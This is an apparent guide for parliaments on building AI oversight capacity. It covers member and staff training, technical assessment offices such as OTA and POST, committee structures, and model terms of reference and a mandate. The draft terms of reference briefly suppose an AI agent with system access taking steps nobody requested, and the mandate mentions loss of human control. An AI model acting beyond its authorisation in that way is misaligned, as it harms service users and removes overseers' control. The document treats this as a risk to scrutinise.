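*AI Education as State Capacity* (Mehmood, Naseer and Chen, 2024) reports the trial closest to AI safety, which involved senior Pakistani officials. Workshops on AI made officials more willing to adopt it and to fund digitisation, while training in AI fairness activism made them less willing to do either. The content of a course can therefore raise or lower public funding. In 2021 the same team registered a plan, *Training Policymakers in AI*, to compare training on AI's benefits with training on its dangers, but the 2024 results are about fairness.

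A parliament could run a small trial. The clerk draws lots to decide which members get a briefing before the first AI debate, and someone who doesn't know who was briefed then scores every member's questions. Members talk to each other, which is good for the parliament but may make the briefing's effect look smaller than it is. *When one state legislator changes their position, expect others to follow* (Zelizer 2019) describes how a change of mind spreads among colleagues.

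### What an election does to training

Suppose that the hypothetical parliament gives all 150 members the three-hour course at the start of the term, and gives its four researchers and the committee clerk 40 hours of training each. Half the members lose their seats at each election, and one of the five staff leaves in each term. If parliament does not train the newcomers, 75 trained members and four trained staff will remain after the first election.

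| Group | Trained at the start | After one election | After two elections | Cost of training newcomers, each term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 150 | 75 | about 38 | 225 hours |
| Staff | 5 | 4 | about 3 | 40 hours |

After two elections, a quarter of the trained members remain, compared with nearly two thirds of the trained staff. Staff leave one at a time, so those who stay can teach the replacement. Staff also use what they learned for every committee they serve.

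This calculation depends on the assumed rate of staff turnover. If about 13% of staff leave each year, half will be gone within a term and their advantage will disappear. A parliament that pays much less than ministries or banks should check its own turnover records before relying on the result.

Members still need their three hours of training, because even when a researcher writes the question, only a member can press a minister who avoids it. The course is much more useful early in a term. A member who takes it in the first three months has nearly five years to use it, while one who takes it in the final year has an even chance of losing the seat within months.

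### Training from AI companies

In August 2026 Pakistan launched an AI leadership programme for senior officials with Alibaba Cloud, which sells cloud computing and AI services, and Ignite, a Pakistani technology fund. The programme covers AI strategy, governance and practical uses in government, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Pakistan launches AI leadership programme for public sector with Alibaba Cloud and Ignite* (2026). Any company could offer similar training to a parliament.

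Legislatures have good reasons to accept training from AI companies. A company's engineers know its systems better than anyone else in the country, and they can demonstrate them. The training is often free. The CPA reports that many parliaments, particularly in developing countries, can't get the technical expertise they need to assess risks, and for some of them the alternative may be no training at all.

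Training run by AI companies risks capture even when everything taught is true. A company can teach an accurate course on what AI does for hospitals and schools, leave out how to check a supplier's test results, and make members more eager to buy. The 2024 trial in Pakistan makes this a realistic worry.

Companies may also gain more by training staff than by training members. *Limits of Lobbying* describes four US experiments in which a nonpartisan staffer influenced legislators more than professional lobbyists or a passionate public advocate did. Members discount what a lobbyist tells them, but they are less likely to discount the same idea from their own researcher, who may have picked it up on a company's course.

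A parliament that accepts company help should set these conditions:

- Parliament's staff write the syllabus and chair every session. Company speakers get no more than a quarter of the hours and don't teach the sessions on evaluations or existing laws.
- Speakers declare who pays them, and the clerk publishes this with the slides. The rule also applies to academics and campaign groups, including AI safety charities.
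- A regulator, an independent academic or a consumer group speaks in the same session as the company.
- A company can't teach while a committee is investigating it or while it is bidding for a contract that parliament will scrutinise.
- Members and staff don't accept travel, hotels or gifts.

Disclosure is the easiest of these measures to adopt and probably the weakest. Beginners can't correct for a speaker's bias when they don't know what the speaker left out, so including an independent speaker matters more.

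### The minimum version

The smallest training programme that still works takes about two weeks of one researcher's time. The researcher spends the first week studying the systems in the stocktake, the IPU's brief on extreme risks and its 90-minute webinar on the same subject. The IPU held the webinar in English, French, Spanish and Arabic and said it would publish a video of it. In the second week, the researcher briefs each committee member individually for half an hour, using one printed page, or six hours in total for a committee of 12. The committee then holds a two-hour practice hearing.

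This training only works if the head of research frees the researcher from other work for both weeks. The committee must also have a real hearing with a minister or supplier within the next month, because members will forget most of what they don't use. If none is scheduled, the committee should fix a date before the researcher starts. The researcher should save the briefing pages and the list of questions where a successor can find them, and the clerk should book the next round of training for the first three months after the election.

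## Getting independent technical advice

A researcher with 40 hours of training can see that a supplier's test report leaves something out, but usually can't find out what. That takes someone independent of the company and the ministry who can run the software, read the contract and talk to the staff who use it. The hypothetical parliament will need such a person by month six to judge the test results for the benefits software, which the welfare minister should hand over then.

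### Four ways to get an answer

A technology assessment is an independent study, done for a parliament, of a technology's effects and the policy options. A parliament can ask its research service for a short assessment, pay a university or academy for a full one, keep a panel of experts on call, or build a permanent office. The table gives rough estimates for the hypothetical parliament. An expert-day is one day of paid work by an outside specialist.

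| Route | Time | Outside cost | Parliament's own staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research service briefing | 3 to 10 working days | None | One researcher |
| Commissioned study | 5 to 8 months | About 120 expert-days | One researcher for 15 days |
| Panel on call | 2 months to set up, then a few days per question | About 30 expert-days a year | Half a day a week |
| Permanent office | 2 to 5 years to build | Extra studies as needed | A head and three analysts, about 880 days a year |

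A briefing is enough when someone else has already published the answer. According to the IPU, the legislative consultancy of Brazil's Chamber of Deputies drew on other countries' experience in 2024 to compare ways of regulating AI. The Chamber set up its special committee on AI the following year. In South Korea, the National Assembly's research service reported on the AI Basic Act before it took effect in January 2026. Ministries can still adjust the detailed rules at that stage.

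The researcher can even be an intern. Scarff, in *Parliamentary Responses to Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed the work of 12 legislatures for the Scottish Parliament during an internship, mainly by searching their websites. He chose most of them because they work in English, so the review covers no low-resource parliaments.

According to *Parliament in focus Uganda* (Draman, Titriku and colleagues, 2017), Uganda's parliamentary research department had 34 staff and about $600,000 a year to serve 28 committees. Its target was 600 policy briefs a year, so each brief would have cost about $1,000 if the staff had met the target and done nothing else. Members marked many requests as urgent, which made it harder for researchers to do good work.

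A commissioned study is useful when a legislature has a question about its own country that nobody has answered yet. Austria's parliament commissioned its AI monitoring report from the Institute of Technology Assessment at the Austrian Academy of Sciences, which already had the specialists. Any country with an academy or a good university can do the same.

Such a study can cost much more than 120 days of expert time and still be late. The US Congress allowed its audit office, now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), up to $500,000 for a trial assessment and asked for results by June 2002. GAO consulted 35 outside experts on biometric checks at borders and published that November, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*.

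With a panel on call, a committee can send a supplier's answer to three specialists on Monday and have their comments by Thursday. But the panel needs clearly defined tasks. The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which served Congress until 1995, had an advisory council of ten outside experts and two senior officials. Emilio Daddario, the former congressman who introduced the first bill to create OTA, told a hearing in 1977 that the council came out of "a hurried effort" and had an ill-defined role. For the hypothetical parliament, ten people giving three days a year each would be enough, if their letters of appointment specify that they will check suppliers' claims, comment on terms of reference and review drafts.

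### The record of permanent offices

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 because members felt, as Representative Chuck Mosher put it, "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies". OTA's budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995, and for its last decade the law capped its staff at 143, not counting contractors. It produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents in a little over two decades, or roughly 34 a year. OTA's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* contrasts the office's deeper, more technical work with the rapid information that Congress gets from the Congressional Research Service.

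Congress took some care to make the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) independent. Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, sat on its board. OTA began a study only when a committee chair or the board asked for one, or when the director had consulted the board. Government agencies had to supply the information it requested, and the board could issue subpoenas. OTA set out options without recommending any.

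Congress still closed OTA in 1995, when a new majority was looking for cuts. Members who wanted it closed argued that it duplicated the work of the research service, GAO and the National Academies. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, later wrote that OTA's reports too often came well after Congress had decided. Participants in a 2018 workshop at Georgetown University attributed the delay to wide-ranging studies and rigorous peer review, which could take 18 months or more.

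Critics also accused OTA of bias, above all over President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised OTA's quality control but claimed that some OTA staff had set out to discredit the plan. OTA's director had three analysts review the disputed study, and when they defended it, Heritage called them unsympathetic to missile defence too. Rush Holt, a physicist and former congressman, said in 2016 that OTA had simply seen that the technology would not work as claimed. He may well be right, but an advisory office that criticises a project the government favours can lose the political support it needs to survive, even if the criticism is correct.

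Events after 1995 count against the claim of duplication. GAO took over technology assessment and completed 16 assessments between 2002 and 2019, about one a year. OTA's 34 a year included many short papers, but these explain only part of the gap. In 2019 GAO set up a dedicated science and technology team and planned to increase the number of analysts from 49 to 140, roughly the size of OTA before Congress closed it. The law that created OTA is still in force, but Congress does not fund the office.

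The UK Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) started much smaller. When members asked for public funding in the 1980s, the government told them to demonstrate a need first, so they raised the money themselves and opened POST as a charity in 1989. By 1992 it had three specialist advisers. Parliament began paying for it in 1993 and made it permanent in 2001, after members had relied on its short briefings for more than a decade. POST's *Reports and documents* now lists rapid responses, which partly address the problem of advice arriving late.

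POST also takes on doctoral students as fellows for a few months, and research councils pay for them. A review for POST, *Understanding the outcomes and impacts from PhD policy fellowship schemes*, found that a fellowship can change a student's career, which probably helps POST attract good applicants. A small parliament could arrange similar fellowships with one university.

Germany's Bundestag has had a technology assessment office since 1990. A research institute in Karlsruhe runs it under a contract that the Bundestag renews every few years, and a parliamentary committee chooses the studies. Parliament therefore gets permanent expertise without having to employ the staff, and can change the provider if the work is poor. The office can also work quickly. It published a paper on ChatGPT in April 2023, within five months of the chatbot's release.

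Setting up an advisory office can take years, as Spain's Oficina C shows. Scientists began campaigning for scientific advice to parliament in 2018. The Congress of Deputies set up the office with Spain's national science foundation in 2021, and it published its first reports, including one on AI in health, in 2022.

The newest proposal is a European Parliament AI observatory, which members requested in the same November 2026 resolution that called for an international agreement. The unit would support committees, evaluate AI laws once they are in force and study AI's effects on democratic processes, according to The Brussels Times. The resolution is non-binding, according to TRT Haber's *Avrupa Parlamentosu'ndan yapay zeka kullanımına denetim çağrısı*. Update EU's *AI píše pozměňovací návrhy i otázky pro Evropskou komisi* reports that the observatory would rely on existing structures, at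 no extra cost.

Setting up an observatory at no extra cost means taking staff away from other work. The European Parliament may be able to spare them, since it already has a research service and a technology assessment panel, STOA. In the hypothetical parliament, one person working on an observatory would be a quarter of the research service.

A parliament whose committee can pay for only one commissioned study a year should not set up its own technical advice office yet. A better first step is to add one technical post to its research service, then contract an outside research institute, as Germany's parliament does, if demand grows. An office with four full-time staff would provide about 880 days of work a year, as much as seven commissioned studies of 120 days each. An office does keep its knowledge from one study to the next and can answer urgent questions quickly, so it might be a reasonable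 choice for a parliament that regularly needs four or five studies a year.

### What outside support did in Uganda

POST also helped African parliaments develop their own sources of advice. From 2008 to 2012 it worked with the Parliament of Uganda, with funding from the Gatsby Charitable Foundation. POST trained Ugandan staff to summarise scientific information, hosted several in its UK offices, and in 2008 helped launch Africa's first scheme pairing members of parliament with scientists. In 2015 and 2016 it hosted two research staff each from Kenya and Malawi for a month, according to POST's *International*.

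There is little evidence on results, and much of it comes from people involved in the programme. Most of the 12 library and research staff interviewed for POST's *Use of Scientific and Technological Evidence within the Parliament of Uganda* (2011) thought the programme had a positive effect. Chandrika Nath, who managed the programme, co-wrote its final evaluation in 2015.

Draman and colleagues, writing five years after the programme ended, found that the research department had its own science and technology section and strong backing from the Speaker and the Clerk. But the department had begun as a small section in 1999, and several other donors had paid for its growth, so POST can take only part of the credit. POST's programme had tried out external peer review, but this did not become routine, and in 2017 the department had no formal outside check on its work.

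A later programme did more to raise demand. In August 2016 the research department held a Research Week with the Uganda National Academy of Sciences, which 242 members attended. Members sent in more requests that week than the department normally aimed for in a month, and demand stayed higher for the following year. Ghana's parliament held its own Research Week in 2017. INASP's *Towards better use of evidence in Parliaments* adds that, after two years of training, the researchers were doing work that the parliament had given to outside consultants.

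British aid paid for that support as part of a £15.7 million programme in several countries. Itad's *BCURE Evaluation* (2018) concluded that building the capacity to use evidence takes a politically informed approach on several fronts. This fits Uganda, where the leadership wanted the research. A parliament that accepts similar help should ask its partner to keep reviewing drafts by email after the project ends. That would take the partner a few days a year and preserve the part of the support that Uganda lost.

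### What a parliament can get for free

The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, is the best free starting point on what AI systems can do and how they go wrong, but its evidence is now a year old. The UN's scientific panel on AI will publish every year, and governments asked it to inform policy but not prescribe it. On AI and elections, committees can use EPTA's *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy* (2024), written jointly by the network of European parliaments' technology assessment offices. STOA's *AI-related activities* collects the European Parliament's own studies.

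AI safety institutes publish test results, methods and sometimes tools. The UK's institute built Inspect, free software for testing models that a university team could use in a commissioned study. In 2025 Singapore's institute led a joint exercise that tested models' safeguards in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Malay. The results give parliaments whose citizens speak one of these languages some evidence of how well the safeguards work in it, which would have been expensive to produce themselves.

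An institute can also advise a parliament directly. Most institutes answer to a minister and test models under confidentiality agreements with the companies, so a committee is unlikely to get unpublished results. But it can ask an institute, including a foreign one, how it would test a given system, what result would worry it and who else could run the test. If the country has its own institute, the committee can ask the government to let the institute's scientists brief members without a ministry official in the room.

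All this material describes models, but a committee is usually worried about a service that uses one. The scientists who wrote it can't know whether a ministry bought a system without tests, whether the contract lets the supplier change the model overnight, or whether the staff who used to check claims by hand have retired. Nor can they know how well the system handles the local dialect or whom the grid operator would call in an emergency at night. Only people inside the country can find this out, so a parliament should spend its own money on that work.

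### A commission, step by step

The hypothetical parliament finishes its stocktake at the end of month three and begins a commission in month four. The commission takes 24 weeks to reach publication, and the government replies within 60 days, just before the end of the first year.

The committee spends the first two weeks settling the question the study will answer. It should be able to name a minister whose actions the answer could change. "What are the risks of AI in public services?" is too broad and would produce a general overview. Government and opposition members should both approve the question, because each side will tend to distrust a study that only the other requested.

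The next step is to set the scope, which largely means deciding what to leave out. A team with 120 days can look closely at about five services. The committee should list what it has excluded, so that nobody later assumes the team examined the police, for example, and found no problems.

During weeks three to six, the clerk invites three or four universities or institutes to bid and asks every proposed team member to declare jobs, consultancies, shares, research grants and free computing credits from the past three years. In a small country almost every specialist will have something to declare, so the rule should exclude only those who have ties to the suppliers under study or who helped a ministry choose the system. No two team members should have worked for the same company.

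The team needs access to the systems to learn anything new. OTA had a legal right to information from government agencies, but this committee has no similar right. It also can't summon companies, so it should go through the ministry, which as the customer can ask its supplier for test results, error logs and a trial account. The chair should write to each minister before the study starts and set a deadline. If a ministry refuses, the team should record the refusal in the published study, and the minister can explain it to the committee.

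The team then works for 12 weeks. Two reviewers read the draft in weeks 19 to 21, one chosen by government members and the other by the opposition. In the missile defence dispute, the reviewers' verdict might have carried more weight if OTA's director had not picked them himself. The ministries see the draft at the same time and can correct facts but cannot veto it.

The contract sets publication for a fixed date in week 24. Some findings should stay in a confidential annex, since a list of weak points in the power grid would also help an attacker. The annex should contain only those details, and the public version should state that the annex exists.

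The committee still has to decide who turns findings into recommendations. OTA's reports left out recommendations, and Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, defended that choice by arguing that many members want a trustworthy account of their options and do not want to be told what to do. But no minister has to reply to a list of options. The committee can avoid this problem if the team sets out options with their costs, and members then choose among them and address each recommendation to a named office-holder. The government's reply should accept or reject each recommendation, with a reason and a date. Where parliament's rules do not require a reply, the chair can announce a hearing with the minister for day 61.

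### Draft terms of reference

The committee in the invented parliament could adopt the following text almost as it stands.

1. Question: Which public services depend on an AI model that a foreign company controls, and what happens to the people who use those services if the model fails or misbehaves?
2. Meaning of "depend": Without the model, staff could not meet legal deadlines or keep people safe for one week.
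3. Scope: Welfare payments, the power grid, public hospitals, tax collection and emergency calls. The study does not cover banks, elections or the armed forces.
4. Events to examine for each service: (a) the supplier withdraws the model for two weeks; (b) the supplier changes the model without notice and its error rate doubles; (c) an AI agent with access to the system takes steps that nobody requested; (d) an attacker gets in through the supplier's connection.
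5. Findings for each event: who would notice and how soon, what staff would do instead, how many people it would affect, and what the contract provides on notice, records and leaving the supplier.
6. Evidence: contracts, error logs, interviews with staff who use the system, and at least one practical test or rehearsal.
7. Team and budget: two specialists for 60 days each, with interests declared and published.
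8. Results: a table of services, a text of no more than 30 pages, a two-page summary, options with estimated costs and, if necessary, a confidential annex.
9. Dates: draft in week 18, publication in week 24, government reply within 60 days.

Item 4 separates failure from misbehaviour because they do damage in different ways. If the 100,000 claims in the earlier fraud-software example arrive over a year, the ministry handles 400 each working day. If the software stops and staff can check only 150 a day by hand, 250 claims a day go unprocessed, and after two weeks 2,500 people are waiting for a decision. The backlog is serious, but everybody knows on the first morning that the software has stopped.

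Suppose an update doubles the software's 5% error rate on honest claims. Another 4,950 people a year would come under suspicion, about 20 a day, and no error message would appear. If the ministry took six months to notice, the update would have harmed nearly as many people as the two-week breakdown delayed. Ministries usually have some plan for a breakdown but probably have none for events (b) and (c), so the team should spend more of its time on those.

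### Signs that the advice is failing

Lateness is the easiest warning sign to spot. If the team misses the date for its draft, the committee should ask for the table of services immediately and take the text later, since even an incomplete table is more useful than a polished volume that arrives after the vote. Committees can also ask for too much short work. Critics of OTA complained in its early years that it wrote too many short analyses, and later that long studies took it away from what committees needed.

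When a recommendation begins "The government should consider", usually no one is responsible for acting on it. If the committee can't name the official who would have to act, it should rewrite or drop the recommendation.

Experts with ties to one company are harder to spot, because they may all have different employers. A former engineer, a professor with a company grant, a consultant who installs its products and a start-up founder who depends on its model can all be honest and still share the same assumptions. One warning sign is that every option they list involves buying something. The clerk should compare the experts' declarations and, if one company keeps appearing, replace someone before the work starts. The same test applies to experts from a single campaign group.

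### The minimum version

The smallest version that still works is a ten-day briefing on one service. One researcher spends two days on the free international material, five on the contract and interviews with the staff who use the system, and three writing no more than eight pages. Three outside specialists each spend two unpaid hours on the draft and send written comments, which the clerk publishes with the briefing. A parliament that can't find three specialists at home can ask a university in a neighbouring country or a partner office abroad.

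The head of research has to release the researcher from urgent requests for the full ten days. At least two of the readers must have no tie to the supplier or the ministry, and one of them should have operated a similar system, because people who have run such systems know how they fail. The ministry must show the researcher the contract. If it refuses, the briefing should state this on its first page, and the chair should raise it with the minister at the committee's next meeting.

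## Setting up a committee or cross-party group

Technical advice achieves little unless some group of members is responsible for acting on it. In the hypothetical parliament, the communications committee has so far done this on top of its other work. Once the stocktake ends in month three, members have to decide whether AI needs its own body. An informal group can start within weeks and a temporary committee within a few months, so both are short-term measures. A permanent committee is usually a medium-term one.

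### Six forms

A cross-party group is the quickest to set up. It has no powers of its own, but its members can still use their individual rights to follow up what they learn, for example through written questions to ministers. A subcommittee usually gets its powers and its clerk from the parent committee, which can also block its report. A select committee, set up to inquire into one subject and report, gives members time to concentrate on it but is dissolved just as the follow-up begins. A joint committee of two chambers saves witnesses from appearing twice, if the chambers can agree on its terms. A standing committee continues after an election, but with many new members.

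The last option is to give every existing committee a duty to cover AI. Ireland's lower house, the Dáil, has a similar rule for the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Each of its 17 departmental committees must cover progress on the goals in its work programme and annual report, according to the Committee on Standing Orders and Dáil Reform's *Orders of Reference and Establishment of Committees* (2025).

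The times and staffing below are rough estimates for a parliament of the hypothetical one's size.

| Form | Powers | Time to set up | Staff | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-party group | None of its own | 2 to 4 weeks | Half a day a week | While members stay interested |
| Subcommittee | Usually the parent's | 1 to 2 months | A clerk and a researcher, two days a week each | Usually until the election |
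| Select committee | Those in its founding motion | 1 to 3 months | A clerk and a researcher, nearly full-time | Until its final report |
| Joint committee | Those both chambers grant | 2 to 6 months | The same, shared between chambers | Usually until its final report |
| Standing committee | Full committee powers | 3 to 12 months | A clerk and a researcher, half-time | Permanent |
| Duty on every committee | Those each committee has | 1 to 2 months | About three days a year per committee | Until parliament withdraws it |

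### One AI committee or many

Scarff's review for the Scottish Parliament argues for a single committee because it gives members one point from which to scrutinise everything the government does on AI. A single committee also saves training. If each committee's clerk needs 40 hours of instruction, ten committees need 400. And it gives outsiders, such as an engineer reporting a dangerous system or a foreign AI safety institute with a warning, one place to write to.

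One argument for spreading the work is that AI cuts across the subjects of many committees, as the IPU points out. Members of a health committee know how a hospital runs and see the health minister regularly, so they are better placed than an AI committee to ask what happens when diagnostic software fails. A single AI committee may also give other legislators an excuse to ignore the subject.

The UK's experience suggests that an ordinary committee can do serious work on AI. In September 2026, its Joint Committee on Human Rights reported that existing law was not fit for purpose, partly because regulators could not test AI systems before release or stop dangerous ones. The committee called for an AI bill and a new oversight body, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*.

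Whether parliament needs a new committee should depend on whether an existing one already covers the harm. The welfare minister answers for benefits software, and a committee already oversees that minister. But a model that helps someone make a pathogen concerns the health, interior, defence and digital ministries, so if parliament only divides the work among existing committees, each can assume that another is handling it. A defence committee could take on such risks, but many defence committees meet in private and have little experience with civilian companies.

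This points to a mixed arrangement, in which a small lead body handles frontier AI, emergencies and anything that involves several ministries. Sector committees continue to cover their own sectors, and each names one member as its AI contact. Members also attend each other's hearings, which requires only an invitation. For example, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, sat in as a guest when the UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights questioned the AI minister in February 2026 (transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

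### Ireland's joint committee

Ireland set up its Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence in May 2025, with nine members of the Dáil alongside senators. It has 24 months from its first public meeting to produce a final report. Its terms of reference list 13 tasks, including work on skills, bias, cybersecurity and the environment. None mentions frontier AI or loss of control, though the general wording on risks could cover both. Another task is to help keep Ireland attractive to AI investors, which is awkward for members who may have to press the same companies for answers.

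The committee held hearings between June and November and published its first interim report in December 2025. RTÉ counted 85 recommendations, including one to make the committee permanent. A second report in June 2026 added 39, according to FoxxeLabs' *Irish Oireachtas Committee Demands Independent AI Office as August Deadline Looms* (2026). A third in November added 64, including a ban on smart glasses that can record people secretly, according to The Journal's *'Smart glasses' that can secretly record people could be banned*. The total of 188 recommendations in a year is far more than a single committee can follow up.

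The government acted on one of the committee's main demands. In December the committee wanted the planned national AI Office to have enough independence, money and technical experts, according to eolas Magazine's *Artificial intelligence report*. The government then planned to put the office inside the enterprise department. Its bill, published on 19 June 2026, made the office an independent statutory body, and ministers established it in late July. One of the seven board members is an official from the enterprise department, according to The Irish Times' *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body* (2026).

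The committee probably deserves some credit, though it is hard to say how much. Ireland needed a body to coordinate the EU's AI Act anyway. The second report, which made the point most strongly, came out only ten days before the bill, too late to have shaped it much. The December report had a better chance of influencing it.

The same bill also shows how little an AI committee may control. In January 2026 the minister sent the outline of the bill to the enterprise committee instead of the AI committee. *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (Lynch and Davis, 2026) reports that the enterprise committee held four days of hearings and a public consultation but had published neither the results nor its report by 23 June, the day before the scheduled debate. The bill had 139 sections and was published five days before the debate. Lynch and Davis, parliament's own researchers, ran out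 of time for the detailed comparison with other EU countries that they had planned.

### Australia's Senate committee

The Australian Senate created a select committee on adopting AI on 26 March 2024 and asked it to report by 19 September. The committee took written submissions until 10 May, and the Senate later extended the deadline to 26 November, according to the Senate's *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024). The committee held six public hearings. Eight months is quick for such a broad subject, but the committee had staff to help. The staff list reprinted in the Australian Cinematographers Society's *Senate report on adopting AI* (2024) includes at least five people, more than the hypothetical parliament's entire research service.

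The committee wanted a new AI law that would class general-purpose models as high-risk. It also complained of companies' "disappointing avoidance of this committee's questions", according to TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk*. Two of its six members, McGrath and Reynolds of the opposition Coalition, dissented. Their *Dissenting report* called AI governance one of the century's greatest policy challenges but warned against rules that would deprive the country of AI's benefits.

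The Australian Government (2026) tabled its reply on 1 April 2026, about 16 months after the final report. A general election in May 2025 explains part of the delay. By then, the committee no longer existed and the models its witnesses had described were two years old. Governments can move faster. In 2026 the same government announced rules for frontier AI within a month of a letter from a later joint committee, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

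### Five smaller bodies

The IPU tracker describes five other bodies but records no government reply to any of them.

| Body | Form | What it did | What happened around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malta, committee on IT and AI | Standing committee, approved July 2025 | Hearings in early 2026 on digital education and skills | No government action recorded |
| Poland, subcommittee on AI and algorithm transparency | Permanent subcommittee, January 2024 | Discussed AI ethics and the courts, and heard the digital minister on the draft AI law | The ministry expanded its draft after a public consultation |
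| US House task force on AI | Temporary bipartisan group | Report with policy proposals, December 2024 | A new president cancelled his predecessor's AI order in January 2025 |
| Senegal, RPGI-IA | Cross-party network of members and technical specialists | Works on AI ethics, data and cybersecurity law | No government action recorded |
| Norway, Teknogruppa | Cross-party forum | Seminar on AI in elections, December 2024 | Party leaders had already signed a pledge against deepfakes in November |

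Poland's ministry was responding to a public consultation, and Norway's pledge came before the seminar, so neither is good evidence of the parliamentary body's influence. The US task force reported a few weeks before that Congress ended, so it could not press the next Congress to act. Malta's committee is permanent and can wait for an answer, but its recorded hearings so far have not been about AI safety.

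Ireland's committee has the clearest result, and it was the one that kept publishing while the government was drafting its law. But these examples don't prove that one form works better than another.

### A model mandate

The hypothetical parliament should set up a subcommittee of its communications committee rather than a select committee, because it can't spare a full-time researcher for a select committee. The full house should approve the mandate, since a parent committee cannot delegate powers it lacks. The following text draws on the Irish orders and fills some of their gaps.

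1. **Subject.** The subcommittee examines serious harm from AI systems, through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. This includes harm from frontier AI that companies develop abroad, and the government's readiness for an AI emergency.
2. **Boundaries.** Other committees deal with AI questions that concern one ministry. The subcommittee deals with those that concern several ministries or none. The Speaker settles disputes within ten working days.
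3. **Members.** The subcommittee has seven members, in proportion to the parties' seats. The chair and deputy chair come from opposite sides of the house. In the past three years neither has worked for the ministry responsible for AI or taken money from an AI company.
4. **Guests.** Any other member of parliament may attend and ask questions, but not vote.
5. **Witnesses and papers.** The subcommittee may require ministers, officials and companies operating in the country to attend and to supply documents within 15 working days. Any three members acting together may call one witness in each inquiry.
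6. **Confidential sessions.** The subcommittee may vote to hear evidence in private to protect a security weakness, a genuine trade secret or a person at risk of retaliation. It publishes the subject and the reason within ten days.
7. **Staff.** A clerk and a researcher each work for the subcommittee two days a week.
8. **Reports.** The first report is due six months after the first meeting, and later ones follow yearly. The final report is due nine months before the election. No report contains more than ten recommendations.
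9. **Replies.** Each recommendation names a minister, who accepts or rejects it within 60 days and gives a reason and a date for action. If no reply comes, the Speaker schedules a debate with that minister in the next sitting week.

Clause 1 names frontier AI because members may otherwise spend the whole term on more familiar subjects, which the Irish terms of reference make easy to do. It leaves out economic growth because other committees will cover it.

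For clause 3, parliaments can use the d'Hondt method, which Irish parties use to share out committee chairs. The clerk divides each party's seats by 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the committee places go to the highest results. Suppose the governing party has 80 seats and two opposition parties have 45 and 25. The seven highest results are 80, 45, 40, 26.7, 25, 22.5 and 20, so the governing party gets four places and the others get two and one, which gives the government a majority of one. Clause 5 therefore lets three members call a witness, so that the opposition can summon people the government wishes to protect.

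Clause 5 may be the hardest to get approved. In many countries only a law can require a company to appear or punish it for refusing, and no parliament can compel a supplier that has no office in its country. If the house rejects the clause, the subcommittee can still require papers from the ministry that buys the software.

A company may overuse clause 6 by claiming that everything is a trade secret. The chair should ask it to mark the sensitive passages, then hear the rest in public. Clause 7 requires a tenth of the research service's time, which the head of research has to release in writing.

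A 60-day limit would have given the Australian committee its answer in January 2025. The subcommittee should publish each reply with the chair's assessment, so that readers can see whether the reply contains a commitment. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee did this for its report on AI and copyright. In *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report*, its chair, Baroness Keeley, welcomed the government's change of mind on copyright exceptions, then explained why "best practice" on transparency would be too weak.

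### Hearing the public

The first inquiry should open with a call for evidence. Six weeks is a reasonable time for responses, about what the Australian Senate committee allowed. The clerk should ask no more than five questions, publish them in every language the state uses, and let people answer by voice message or at a local office as well as in writing. A question such as "Has a computer system affected a decision about your benefits, and what happened when you complained?" will produce more useful answers than a request for views on algorithmic accountability.

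Even a good call for evidence will miss many of the people an AI system has harmed, so the subcommittee has to look for them. As the UK human rights committee noted, people often don't know that AI has played a part in a decision about them, so they won't think to send evidence about it.

In the earlier fraud-software example, about 84% of the people the system flags are honest. The subcommittee could have the welfare ministry post its letter to 200 randomly chosen flagged claimants, with replies going straight to the clerk. The ministry would not learn who replied, and the subcommittee would see only the names of those who did. If 60 replied, about 50 would probably be honest, though people with a grievance are more likely to answer. Members should also hear from victims of cloned-voice fraud, staff who check claims and someone who was refused a loan.

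Public evidence will mostly concern present harms, because nobody has yet lived through an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over an AI system. The subcommittee should therefore reserve at least one session for the people who would respond to such events, including emergency doctors, the grid operator and the national cybersecurity team.

A citizens' assembly of fifty people meeting for four weekends would need 400 paid days, not counting travel and facilitators, compared with 120 expert-days for a commissioned study. An assembly suits questions of value on which experts have no special authority, such as how much weight to give the worst plausible harm against the likely one. That question decided third place in the stocktake.

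During its presidency of the Council of the EU in 2024, the Belgian government brought together 60 randomly chosen citizens to discuss AI over three weekends between February and April. The panel produced a set of messages on what EU policy should achieve. But negotiators had agreed the text of the AI Act the previous December, so the panel could no longer change the most important decision on its subject. The panel showed that ordinary people can work through the subject in a few weekends, but it provides little evidence about whether governments will listen to them.

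Before a citizens' assembly meets, parliament can promise to respond to its recommendations. Ireland did this for an assembly on drugs. The Dáil's orders require a special committee to give a reasoned response to each of the citizens' 36 recommendations within nine months of the committee's first public meeting. A parliament that can't make such a promise should save the cost of an assembly and hold more hearings instead.

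### Signs that the body is failing

When a committee or group lacks staff, its members soon end up reading out questions that a lobbyist or ministry official has drafted. Cross-party groups are especially exposed to outside influence because a company or charity may offer to run the secretariat for free and will then suggest the speakers. The group should publish who pays for its support and let members choose every witness.

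A chair who recently ran the department, or hopes to run it soon, may be too close to the ministry. Membership of a governing party is a weaker sign of this. Ireland's AI committee has had chairs from a governing party and still pushed for a more independent AI Office than the government had planned. A better test is whether the chair has ever called a witness the minister would have preferred to avoid.

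Committees with overlapping mandates duplicate hearings and let ministers choose which advice to hear. In May 2026 Ireland's media committee recommended a ban on infinite scrolling (The Irish Times, *Committee stops short of under-16 social media ban*, 2026). In October the children's committee wanted platforms to switch off addictive features by default (The Irish Times, *Addictive online features should be disabled by default*, 2026). The two committees mostly agree on this, and a joint report would have been harder to ignore. Clerks can prevent such duplication by exchanging lists of planned inquiries every three months.

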